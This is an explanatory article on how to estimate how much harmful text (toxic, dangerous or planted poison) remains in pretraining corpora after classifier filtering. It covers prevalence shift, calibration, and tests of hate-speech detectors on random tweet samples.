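# Estimating how much harmful content remains in a filtered corpus under prevalence shift

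## What remains after filtering, and the quantities that describe it

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across hundreds of billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This collection of text, or corpus, includes material that developers would rather the model did not learn from, such as abuse, knowledge useful for building weapons, and passages planted to corrupt the model. Developers therefore filter the corpus automatically and train on what is left. No filter catches everything, and estimating how much harmful text remains is hard. Harmful text is rare on the web but common in benchmark sets, the labelled collections on which developers train and test their filters. Statisticians call such a difference prevalence shift when only the frequency of harmful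 text changes and the texts within each class, harmful or harmless, look the same.

### From scores to a filtered corpus

To filter a corpus, a developer scores each document with a classifier, often a small language model trained on labelled examples, and removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI developer Anthropic used this procedure to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The most accurate classifier was a large model working from a written prompt, but it was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so Anthropic used a much smaller model instead.

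*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered in two stages to avoid running a classifier on every document. The first stage selected documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, and a classifier then scored only those documents. Of the 409,935,485 documents in the main corpus, more than 90% contained fewer than two of the terms and needed no further review.

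Choosing a threshold is a matter of judgement, and the choice strongly affects how many documents are removed. For the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues used a second corpus of about 89 million documents. The same classifier removed 4.96% of this corpus at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5, a difference of some 2.6 million documents.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report the tradeoffs of moving a filter's threshold, using medical text as a safe stand-in for dangerous text. At the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances catching the target documents against catching others by mistake, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in the corpus. They chose a lower threshold that removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. For a different purpose, they needed documents that were almost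 certainly medical, so they used a strict threshold. The resulting set was 94% medical but missed about half of the medical documents in the corpus.

### What counts as harmful

Counting harmful documents requires a written definition of a harmful document. The three kinds of content that filters target are hard to define for different reasons.

Toxic text is abusive, hateful or exploitative, or encourages people to hurt themselves or others. Much useful text discusses these harms. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) therefore separate "toxic" pages, which promote a harm, such as a page romanticising suicide, from "topical" pages, which discuss one, such as clinical guidelines on eating disorders. They prompted GPT-4 Omni, a language model, to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, a raw archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned-up corpora.

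| Corpus | Pages labelled toxic | Pages labelled topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Under the narrow definition, the raw crawl has a slightly higher share of harmful pages than FineWeb. A broader definition that included topical pages would reverse the order, with at least 10.6% for FineWeb and at most 7.5% for the crawl. These are the shares that a model flagged, and the true shares may differ. On 491 expert-labelled pages, the model with the same prompt flagged 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged as toxic were toxic.

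Dangerous text contains knowledge that could help someone do serious damage. Chen and colleagues point out that much of it is dual-use, because general scientific knowledge helps malicious and legitimate users alike. As a proxy for dangerous text, O'Brien and colleagues used examples from 24,453 biology papers associated with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. An estimate based on their filter would measure how much text of that sort remained, which is not quite the same as how much dangerous text remained.

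Defining even an ordinary subject such as medicine requires many decisions about what to include. Glarou and Jaggi's definition includes virology and human disease but excludes epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy. They instruct labellers to judge a document by its subject, not its vocabulary. An article on how influenza spreads could presumably be labelled either medical or non-medical.

Poisoned text is even harder to define by subject. Someone plants it to make the trained model misbehave in a way they chose, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears, and the rest of the text may look ordinary. A definition has to refer to the planter's purpose or the effect on the model, and a reader cannot see either in the text.

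All the quantities that follow presuppose one written definition and a labeller, the person or language model whose judgement stands as the true label.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Take a target corpus, meaning the collection whose harmful share the developer wants to know, and let it contain N documents. Four rates describe what a filter does to it:

- p, the prevalence, is the share of documents that are truly harmful.
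- r, the sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags.
- f, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags.
- q is the share of all documents that the filter flags and removes.

There are Np harmful documents. The filter catches Nrp of them and misses Np(1 − r). Of the N(1 − p) harmless documents it removes Nf(1 − p) by mistake. Adding the two kinds of flagged document and dividing by N gives the flagged share:

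q = rp + f(1 − p)

Precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is rp/q. Unlike r and f, precision and calibration depend on how common harmful text is in the collection. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the documents scored 0.8 are harmful.

Suppose N is 400 million, p is 0.1%, r is 95% and f is 1%. These figures are invented, though N is close to the size of O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus.

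| | Flagged and removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 380,000 (caught) | 20,000 (missed) | 400,000 |
| Harmless | 3,996,000 (removed by mistake) | 395,604,000 (rightly kept) | 399,600,000 |
| Total | 4,376,000 | 395,624,000 | 400,000,000 |

The filter flags 1.094% of the corpus, but only 8.7% of the flagged documents are harmful. Harmless documents so outnumber harmful ones that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging 95% of the harmful ones. The filter misses 20,000 harmful documents.

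The residual prevalence is the harmful share of the documents that the filter kept. Divide the missed documents by the kept ones and N cancels:

residual prevalence = Np(1 − r) / N(1 − q) = p(1 − r)/(1 − q)

In the example this comes to about 5 harmful documents per 100,000 kept, down from 100 per 100,000 before filtering.

The false positive rate barely affects residual prevalence. Doubling f to 2% lowers precision to about 4.5% and removes nearly four million more harmless documents, but residual prevalence rises only from 5.06 to 5.11 per 100,000. Sensitivity matters more because the number of missed documents is proportional to 1 − r. Lowering sensitivity from 95% to 90% doubles the missed documents to 40,000, while raising it from 95% to 99% cuts them to 4,000. Doubling p also doubles the number missed.

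The amount of harmful content that remains therefore depends almost entirely on the prevalence p and the filter's sensitivity r, and a developer cannot get either from the filter's output. The output gives q, and labelling a sample of the flagged documents gives precision. The product of q and precision is rp, the harmful documents caught as a share of the corpus, here 0.095%. But many pairs of p and r have that product, and the removed documents don't show which pair is correct. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 95%, the filter catches 380,000 harmful documents and misses 20,000. With a prevalence of 0.19% and a sensitivity of 50%, it also catches 380,000 but misses another 380,000.

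Chen and colleagues read samples of the text their classifier had flagged and found that it matched the harmful information they meant to remove. This is evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show how much the filter missed, because the check would have given the same result if half the harmful text were still in the corpus.

Developers have tended to publish less than this. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of how much they removed or how they judged the filtering's success. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering for sexual content and personal data in the language model Beam's data, but gives no figure for the amount removed or left.

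### Why a filter cannot count its own misses

Suppose the developer runs the filter again on the 395,624,000 documents it kept. Each scored below the threshold the first time and will score the same again, so the filter flags nothing. Classify and count, which estimates prevalence as the share of documents flagged, therefore gives a residual prevalence of zero, even though the 20,000 harmful documents remain. It would also give zero for a filter with a sensitivity of 5%. Adjusting the count for the filter's error rates cannot correct the estimate, because the filter's sensitivity on the kept documents is zero by construction.

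On the unfiltered corpus the same method errs in the other direction. It gives 1.094%, about eleven times the true prevalence.

Chen and colleagues describe their filtered dataset as containing only harmless content, and add in brackets "as determined by the classifier". Without that qualifier, they would be claiming that the content is harmless, rather than that the classifier judged it to be.

This circularity can also involve more than one model, which makes it harder to spot. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on labels produced by their GPT-4 Omni prompt, then tested it on further labels from the same prompt. HarmFormer found 81% of the pages that the prompt had labelled toxic. If the prompt wrongly labelled a page safe and HarmFormer did too, the test counted HarmFormer as correct. The expert-labelled pages are a better check, but not a fully independent one,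 because the researchers first used another GPT-4 Omni prompt to cut a million pages down to about 50,000 candidates. They designed that prompt to let through anything remotely relevant, and it missed none of the roughly 200 pages they tried it on. Still, a harmful page of a type that the model does not recognise had little chance of reaching the experts, so the measured sensitivity of 79% may be somewhat too high.

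Social media companies met the same problem earlier. Facebook used to highlight its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that its own systems had found before any user reported it. The rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%. But it covers only removed posts, and Facebook (2021) conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company treats prevalence as its most important metric instead. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still covers prevalence in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and says AI tools will help measure it in later editions. This could make the measurement circular again, to the extent that the measuring system misses the same posts as the enforcing system.

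### Documents, tokens and views

The example counted documents. Other units give other answers, sometimes very different ones.

Harmful passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. They built a filter that removes individual tokens, again using medicine as a stand-in for harmful content, and compared it with a document filter by training models on text filtered at a range of thresholds. When both filters reduced the models' performance on medical text by the same amount, the token filter reduced their performance on biology less. They interpret this as equal sensitivity at higher precision. A document can therefore be a poor unit for counting what remains, because a long page with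 one dangerous paragraph counts as either wholly harmful or wholly harmless, depending on the definition.

How a filter scores long documents also affects what remains. O'Brien and colleagues split them into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored too high. Glarou and Jaggi averaged the chunks into a single representation before scoring it, which could dilute one harmful passage in an otherwise harmless long text.

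Document length also varies by source. In O'Brien and colleagues' smaller corpus, web pages make up half of the tokens but only about 23% of the documents, because much of the rest consists of short question-and-answer items and academic texts. If one web page in a thousand is harmful, harmful pages are as long as the average web page, and nothing else in the corpus is harmful, then prevalence is about 0.023% by documents and 0.05% by tokens.

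Glarou and Jaggi's filter removes 20% of the tokens in their corpus, with a precision of 0.45 measured over documents. Because one figure counts tokens and the other counts documents, their product, 9%, estimates the share of the corpus that is medical text caught by the filter only if medical and non-medical documents are about equally long.

Social media companies often measure harmful content by counting views. Facebook (2019) says it measures how often people see violating content because a few posts may attract most of the attention while others go unseen. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers, and reports the percentage of views that went to videos breaking its rules.

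In pretraining, the closest equivalent to a view is one pass of the model over a document. Developers may repeat some sources on purpose, and filtering also causes some repetition. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their filtered and unfiltered models to train on the same number of tokens, so they trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the smaller dataset. If the developer in the invented example did the same, replacing the 4,376,000 removed documents with random repeats of kept ones, the model would train on harmful documents about 20,221 times instead of 20,000. The difference is trivial here, but it would not be if the developer repeated a favoured source ten times and the missed documents were concentrated in it.

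The harmful content left in a filtered corpus can be reported as a share or as an absolute count. Five per 100,000 and 20,000 documents describe the same filtered corpus, but if the corpus were ten times larger, with the same p, r and f, the share would stay the same and the count would rise to 200,000. The share is the right figure for comparing two filters or two corpora of different sizes. The count matters more if some fixed number of documents is enough to teach a model something, which is a particular worry with planted poison. Glarou and Jaggi's estimate that 15% of medical documents would remain is a third kind of figure, 1 − r, which is a share of the harmful documents and not of the corpus. Converting it to either of the other two requires p.

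## Prevalence shift, and why calibration on a benchmark does not carry over

A developer who lacks p and r for the target corpus can measure both on a benchmark set. But even if the classifier's scores are calibrated there, averaging its scores on a web corpus can overestimate the amount of harmful content by a factor of more than a hundred. This method counts a thousand corpus documents scored 0.8 as about 800 harmful ones, which would be correct on the benchmark but may not be on the corpus.

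### Calibration belongs to a population

Write X for the text of a document, Y for its true label (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless) and s(X) for its score. The classifier is calibrated for a population if, for every score a that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = a) = a

The left side is the harmful share of that population's documents with score a. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples that differ in prevalence. Calibration is also different from accuracy. A classifier that gave every document a score of 0.5 would be useless as a filter, even though it would be perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half the documents are harmful.

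When a classifier is calibrated on a corpus, its average score there equals the share of documents that are harmful. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves this by grouping documents with the same score. Within each group, the score equals the harmful share, so the sum of all the scores equals the number of harmful documents.

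A hypothetical classifier that gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, shows how calibration on a benchmark fails elsewhere. The benchmark set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents. The target corpus has a million documents, of which 0.1% are harmful.

| | Benchmark: harmful / harmless | Harmful share | Corpus: harmful / harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9 | 900 / 100 | 90% | 900 / 99,900 | 0.89% |
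| Scored 0.1 | 100 / 900 | 10% | 100 / 899,100 | 0.011% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, where its average score equals the true prevalence of 0.5. On both the benchmark and the corpus, it gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of harmful documents and 10% of harmless ones. But the corpus has 999 harmless documents for every harmful one, so nearly all the documents scored 0.9 there are harmless. The average score on the corpus is 0.18, about 180 times the true prevalence of 0.001.

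### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. In terms of odds (the chance that a document is harmful divided by the chance that it is not), the rule is:

odds of harm given a score = [P(score | harmful) / P(score | harmless)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often harmful documents get that score than harmless ones do. Under prevalence shift the texts within each class look the same in both collections, so this factor is the same too. Let b be the prevalence in the benchmark set and p the prevalence in the target corpus. Writing the rule once for each collection and dividing, the likelihood ratio cancels:

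target odds = benchmark odds × [p/(1 − p)] / [b/(1 − b)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds, before seeing the score, are 1 to 1 on the benchmark set and 1 to 999 in the corpus. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%, as in the table. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) notes that the same formula is popular in credit risk, where lenders use it to adjust estimated default probabilities for a new group of borrowers.

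| Score, calibrated where half the documents are harmful | Corrected for a prevalence of 1% | Corrected for a prevalence of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

Even a perfect statistical model of the benchmark set would need this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives the example of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on a given population. Its scores are calibrated on that population but stop being calibrated when the prevalence changes.

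The correction also magnifies small errors in scores near 1. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size under prevalence shift, but the corresponding error in probability can grow or shrink. Suppose that, on the half-harmful benchmark set, 99% of the documents scored 0.999 are harmful. The score is off by less than one percentage point, which is easy to miss in a small test. After correction to a prevalence of 0.1%, the score for these documents becomes 50%, but the share that is actually harmful is 9%.

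Sensitivity and the false positive rate need no correction under prevalence shift, because each is measured within a single class. A developer could then use the benchmark value of r, but would still need p, which the correction takes as an input. Estimators such as the adjusted count solve for p instead, and they also assume that only the prevalence has changed.

### What else can change

The joint distribution of texts and labels factors in two ways:

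P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(Y) is the prevalence, P(X|Y) is the distribution of texts within each class, P(X) is the overall mix of texts, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a given text is harmful. The name of a shift depends on which of these stay fixed. Writers use the names differently. The table follows González and colleagues, who specify some entries that others leave open.

| | Prevalence, P(Y) | Mix of texts, P(X) | Texts within each class | Chance that a given text is harmful |
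|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | changes | changes | fixed | changes |
| Covariate shift | may change | changes | changes | fixed |
| Concept shift | changes | fixed | changes | changes |

Prevalence shift changes the probability that a given text is harmful only if the evidence is ambiguous. If the text leaves no doubt, the shift has no effect, because odds of zero stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. A score is far more ambiguous than the text it was computed from, so the shift can change the probability of harm at a given score even when the text itself is clear.

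Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, connect prevalence shift and covariate shift to the direction of cause and effect. When someone who already likes a product writes a review, the label (recommends it or not) comes first and shapes the text, which fits prevalence shift. When other shoppers judge whether the review is helpful, the text determines the label, which fits covariate shift. They group toxicity with the covariate shift case because the writer's words cause readers to find a message toxic. Planted poison looks more like prevalence shift, since the planter decides to poison the corpus before writing the text.

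Covariate shift can break a classifier's calibration even when P(Y|X) is fixed, meaning that a labeller would judge a page the same way wherever it appeared. This is because the classifier reduces each page to a score. Suppose that pages promoting self-harm and pages giving clinical advice about it both score 0.8. In the benchmark set, 80% of the pages with this score promote self-harm, but in the corpus only 10% do. The label of every page is the same as before, yet a score of 0.8 now means a 10% chance of harm. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason. Two collections can be related by covariate shift in their full texts but not in their scores, whereas if they are related by prevalence shift in their texts, they are also related by it in their scores.

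### Four hard cases

Toxicity classifiers are often trained on short comments and then used on web pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) used the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from online forums, to score and filter pretraining documents. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining corpus, also trained its classifiers on comments but ran them on single sentences, which are closer to comments in length. Moving from comments to pages is mainly covariate shift, which is how González and colleagues classify a similar change, Twitter's decision to allow longer tweets. Prevalence shift alone does not describe the move to pages, because harmful pages do not look like harmful comments. The chance that a given page is harmful may be fixed in principle, but a classifier trained without long pages has had no opportunity to learn it. There may also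 be some concept shift, if one insult is enough to make a comment toxic but not a 3,000-word page.

It is harder to say whether news articles that quote abuse cause covariate shift or concept shift, because the answer depends on the choice of X. Mendu and colleagues count pages that merely report hateful statements as topical rather than toxic, and most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages of this kind. If the corpus contains more such articles than the benchmark set did, and X is the whole article, this is covariate shift. For a classifier that responds mostly to the abusive words, X is effectively just those words. They usually indicated harm in the benchmark set but usually don't in the corpus, so P(Y|X) has changed, which looks like concept shift. The concept-shift description explains the classifier's errors better.

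Harmful laboratory knowledge may appear in lecture transcripts when the labelled examples were papers, as they were for O'Brien and colleagues. The mix of documents within the harmful class can then change even if the definition of harm stays the same and the filter treats each paper and transcript as before. González and colleagues call this local covariate shift, and compare it to counting plankton by broad group when one hidden species within a group has multiplied. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful papers and 50% of harmful transcripts (invented rates). Its sensitivity is 95% on a benchmark set of papers. In a corpus where 60% of the harmful documents are transcripts and the rest are papers, its sensitivity is 68%, and the share missed rises from 5% to 32%. A developer who had labelled transcripts separately could reweight the two rates, but a benchmark set without transcripts provides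 no rate for them.

A revised policy is the clearest example of concept shift. Glarou and Jaggi's definition of medical text excludes epidemiology. If they decided to include it, thousands of documents might change class. The corpus, and therefore P(X), would stay the same, but the other three distributions would change. The sensitivity measured under the old definition would no longer apply, and adjusting the scores could not fix that. Someone would have to relabel the test documents under the new definition.

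### How length alone changes error rates

Document length can change a filter's error rates even if the filter performs exactly as well on each passage. Suppose a filter splits documents into chunks and flags a document if it flags any chunk, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter does. Let the filter wrongly flag a harmless chunk with probability c, independently of the other chunks. A harmless document of k chunks escapes only if all k escape, so the false positive rate for documents is

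f = 1 − (1 − c)^k

With c at 1% and k at 20, this is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. Sensitivity changes too. The last column below assumes that a harmful document contains exactly one harmful chunk and that the filter flags 80% of harmful chunks.

| Chunks in the document | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 92.6% |

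Sensitivity rises because the filter has more chances to flag a harmless chunk by mistake in the same document as the harmful one. It finds the harmful chunk itself no more often than before.

Independence is a strong assumption. A page about vaccines may use the same alarming vocabulary throughout, so that the filter wrongly flags either most of its chunks or none. If errors always clustered like this, a document's false positive rate would stay at 1% regardless of its length. For real documents of 20 chunks, the rate is probably between 1% and 18%, and a developer would have to measure it.

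A rule that averages the chunk scores errs in the opposite direction. If one chunk of 20 scores 0.9 and the others score 0.05, the average is about 0.09, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the document, even though it would catch the high-scoring chunk on its own.

Mendu and colleagues had to choose such a rule when they tested the Perspective API on web pages. They cut each page into chunks of 500 characters, used the highest chunk score as the page's score, and chose a threshold of 0.4 because it worked best on a development set. A threshold chosen this way suits the page lengths in that set and would flag more harmless pages in a set of longer ones.

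Document length can be measured without labels. A developer who has measured error rates separately for short and long documents can therefore reweight them to match the mix of lengths in the corpus, provided that documents of the same length are otherwise alike in the benchmark and the corpus.

### Why the shifts usually come together

Benchmark builders raise the prevalence of harmful documents on purpose, because a random sample of the web would contain too few to train or test on. Mendu and colleagues cut three million labelled pages to 258,000 for HarmFormer, largely by dropping safe ones. They also tested their tools on an OpenAI moderation set in which 31% of the texts are toxic, compared with the 2–4% that their prompt flagged in web corpora. Dropping harmless documents at random would produce pure prevalence shift, but they also selected pages by source, type of harm and topic, which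 changes the texts within each class.

Benchmark sets also tend to come from wherever labelled text is easy to get, such as comment threads or published papers, while a web corpus includes shops, manuals, forums and fiction. This difference adds covariate shift. The benchmark's definition of harmful content rarely matches the developer's either. Wu and Resnick report that the labels behind the Perspective API mark comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive readers out of a discussion, whereas Mendu and colleagues' definition counts a polite guide to buying drugs on the dark web as toxic. A developer who adopts the second definition but keeps a classifier trained on the first introduces concept shift.

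The prior-odds correction accounts for only one of these changes. Suppose that, because of news reports, harmless documents score 0.9 ten times as often in the corpus as in the benchmark set, while harmful documents get that score as often as before. The likelihood ratio falls to a tenth of its old value, so a document that scores 0.9 has a 0.09% chance of being harmful, not the 0.9% that the correction gives. If the corpus has fewer confusing documents than the benchmark set, the correction can instead underestimate the chance of harm.

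### What unlabelled text can reveal

A developer can't tell which shift has occurred from unlabelled documents alone, even with hundreds of millions of them, because different shifts can produce the same scores. For example, the two-score classifier might give 20% of a new corpus a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1. If only the prevalence p has changed since the benchmark, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2, and p is 12.5%. If the scores still match the probability that a document is harmful, as they did on the benchmark, then p is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. If the high-scoring documents are all harmless news reports and the rest are harmless too, p is zero.

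A method that uses the full texts instead of the classifier's scores has the same problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that even with perfect knowledge of the labelled benchmark distribution and the unlabelled target distribution, which no developer has, the same data can fit both covariate shift and prevalence shift, with a different classifier error rate under each. Any method that estimates the error rate correctly under one assumption is then wrong under the other. This result concerns accuracy, but estimating prevalence is no easier, because Moreo proves that a perfect method for estimating prevalence would also yield a perfect method for predicting accuracy. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar limit for classifiers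 that output a set of possible labels. Without some restriction on P(Y|X) in the target, unlabelled data cannot make those sets both reliable for every class and small enough to be useful.

Unlabelled text can, however, rule out the explanation that only the prevalence changed. Tasche (2025) notes that under prevalence shift the target corpus must be a mixture of the benchmark's harmful and harmless texts. The two-score classifier assigns a score of 0.9 to 90% of harmful documents and 10% of harmless ones, so between 10% and 90% of any mixture must score 0.9. If only 4% of a corpus does, something besides the prevalence has changed. The same is true whenever a filter flags a smaller share of the corpus than its benchmark false positive rate. A corpus that passes this check may still have changed in other ways, since the 20% in the example above is also consistent with the other two explanations.

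Wu and Resnick suggest comparing two independent classifiers. If both give similar prevalence estimates under one assumption and different estimates under the other, the first assumption is more plausible. The comparison is sensible, but it gives weak evidence for web corpora, because two classifiers trained on comments could misjudge the same pages. In their study of comments on news stories in 2022, the choice of assumption determined whether Twitter/X was estimated to be more or less toxic than Reddit towards the end of the year. The gap between the two sets of estimates was much larger than the sampling error.

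Scores can change because the classifier changed, even if the texts did not. In May 2022 the Perspective API changed and began giving many comments much lower scores, which could be mistaken for a drop in toxicity. Wu and Resnick could measure the effect because they had a fixed set of labelled comments to score with both versions.

To tell the shifts apart, a developer needs labels from the target corpus itself. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer a set of tests for this. They mix items from both collections and train a classifier to guess which collection each came from, then use its guesses to estimate how far apart the two distributions are. Measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the total shift splits in two ways:

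total shift = shift in P(Y) + shift in P(X|Y) = shift in P(X) + shift in P(Y|X)

Only the test for P(X) works without target labels. The other tests need only a modest labelled sample, but harmful documents are so rare on the web that even a modest sample with enough of them is expensive to label. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a developer who labels 1,000 random documents can expect to find one that is harmful, far too few to test whether the harmful texts in the corpus resemble those in the benchmark set.

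## What tests on benchmarks and on real text have shown

Researchers have labelled several large random samples of tweets for hate speech, despite the cost. These samples show how detectors that do well on benchmark sets perform on ordinary text. Tests of filters for dangerous knowledge have used synthetic or selected documents, so their figures are less informative about the web.

### Hate speech on one day of Twitter

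*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, it drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four countries where English dominates, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and majority vote determined the label. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

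They then tested publicly available detectors on these tweets: the most downloaded open-source classifiers for each language, the Perspective API, and two small language models given a one-line prompt. For comparison, they ran the same detectors on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a suite of functional tests for known difficulties in detecting hate.

The detectors were evaluated by average precision, which is calculated by ranking all the tweets by score, finding the share that are hateful from the top of the list down to each hateful tweet, and averaging those shares. The detectors' mean average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

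These three figures are not directly comparable, because a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence. The prevalence on HateDay is 0.7%, so the detectors scored about 13 times what chance would give. On a set where a third of the posts are hateful, a random ranking would score about 33%. One English classifier scored 65.9% on the functional tests and 0.6% on HateDay's English tweets, of which about 0.4% are hateful. It was hardly better than chance on real tweets, and its score on the functional tests may mostly reflect the share of test cases that are hateful.

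### Rarity or harder text

Hate is rarer in HateDay, which could have lowered the score, but the tweets might also be harder to classify. Measuring sensitivity and the false positive rate can separate these effects, because rarity alone changes neither.

Tonneau and colleagues report that, with the best detector for each language or country, moderators who reviewed only the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would find 20–40% of the hate in most samples, and reviewing the top 10% would find 70–90%. For *NaijaHate*, an earlier study, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) labelled a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets and found 49 hateful ones, or 0.16%, compared with 31% in English academic datasets. With their best classifiers, reviewing the top 1% would find about 60% of the hate, and reviewing the top 10% would find 76%.

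The table shows the error rates that these figures imply, using the midpoint of each range for HateDay. The last column applies the same error rates to a hypothetical set in which 30% of the tweets are hateful.

| Random sample | Share reviewed | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Precision if 30% were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateDay (0.7% hateful) | 1% | 30% | 0.8% | 21% | 94% |
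| HateDay | 10% | 80% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 78% |
| NaijaHate (0.16% hateful) | 1% | 60% | 0.9% | 9.6% | 97% |
| NaijaHate | 10% | 76% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 77% |

For example, 100,000 tweets at HateDay's average prevalence include 700 hateful ones. The top 1,000 tweets contain 210 of the hateful tweets, a recall of 30%, and 790 of the 99,300 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 0.8%. If 30,000 of the 100,000 tweets were hateful, the same rates would give 9,000 true positives and about 560 false positives, so precision would be 94%.

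The rarity of hateful tweets seems to explain nearly all of the drop in the Nigerian study. The best classifiers had an average precision of about 83% on held-out tweets from a collection in which somewhat under 30% were hateful, but 34% on the random sample. The last column suggests that they would have scored in the eighties on the random sample too if hate had been as common there.

For HateDay, the rarity of hate speech would by itself have caused a larger drop than the one observed. The best detectors averaged a little under 50% on the academic datasets, well below the precision in the last column. They therefore seem to have separated hateful tweets from ordinary ones better than they separated hateful from harmless posts in the academic datasets. This is probably because researchers often collect those datasets by searching for words associated with hate, so many of the harmless posts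 contain the same words, whereas most random tweets look nothing like hate speech.

This calculation is rough because the inputs are rounded, the academic datasets in some languages may contain much less hate than the English ones, and 60% of the Nigerian hate is only about 29 tweets. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact inputs. Even if reviewing the top 1% of HateDay found only 20% of the hate, precision would be 91% on a set that was 30% hateful.

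For a developer filtering a corpus, the sensitivity column matters more than average precision. At HateDay's average prevalence of 0.7%, removing the top 1% of tweets would lower prevalence only to 0.5%. Removing the top 10% would lower it to about 0.16%, but would also remove nearly a tenth of the harmless tweets.

### Where the text itself matters

Differences in text still affect which hateful posts a detector misses. In ten of the twelve samples Tonneau and colleagues studied, hate aimed at political groups was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best detectors ranked outside the top 1%. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, although it makes up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample. Detectors did better where the groups targeted in academic datasets resembled those targeted on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples). Performance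 was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data.

Offensive tweets caused many of the false positives. They were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the sample, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. Some harmless tweets scored highly because they quoted hate to criticise it, and news reports cause the same problem for web filters.

In one test from the Nigerian study, the rarity of hateful tweets could not have lowered the score. Tonneau and colleagues pooled tweets that at least one of ten models had scored highly for hate, and half of them turned out to be hateful. A classifier trained on American posts had an average precision of 84% on held-out posts from its own dataset but only 52% on this set, about what a random ranking would get. These high-scoring tweets were hard to classify, but classifiers trained on Nigerian tweets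 still scored up to 90%. The American classifier wrongly flagged a common Hausa greeting because it contains a string of letters that is a slur in the United States.

The same study shows that a keyword list can miss most hateful tweets outside the collection it helped to create. The researchers built part of their training set by searching for hate-related words and the names of groups that are often attacked. In that part, 92.5% of the hateful tweets contained at least one search term. In the random sample, only three of the 49 hateful tweets did, or about 6%. These percentages are the sensitivity that a filter flagging any tweet with a search term would have had on each set.

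### A newer model on the same day's tweets

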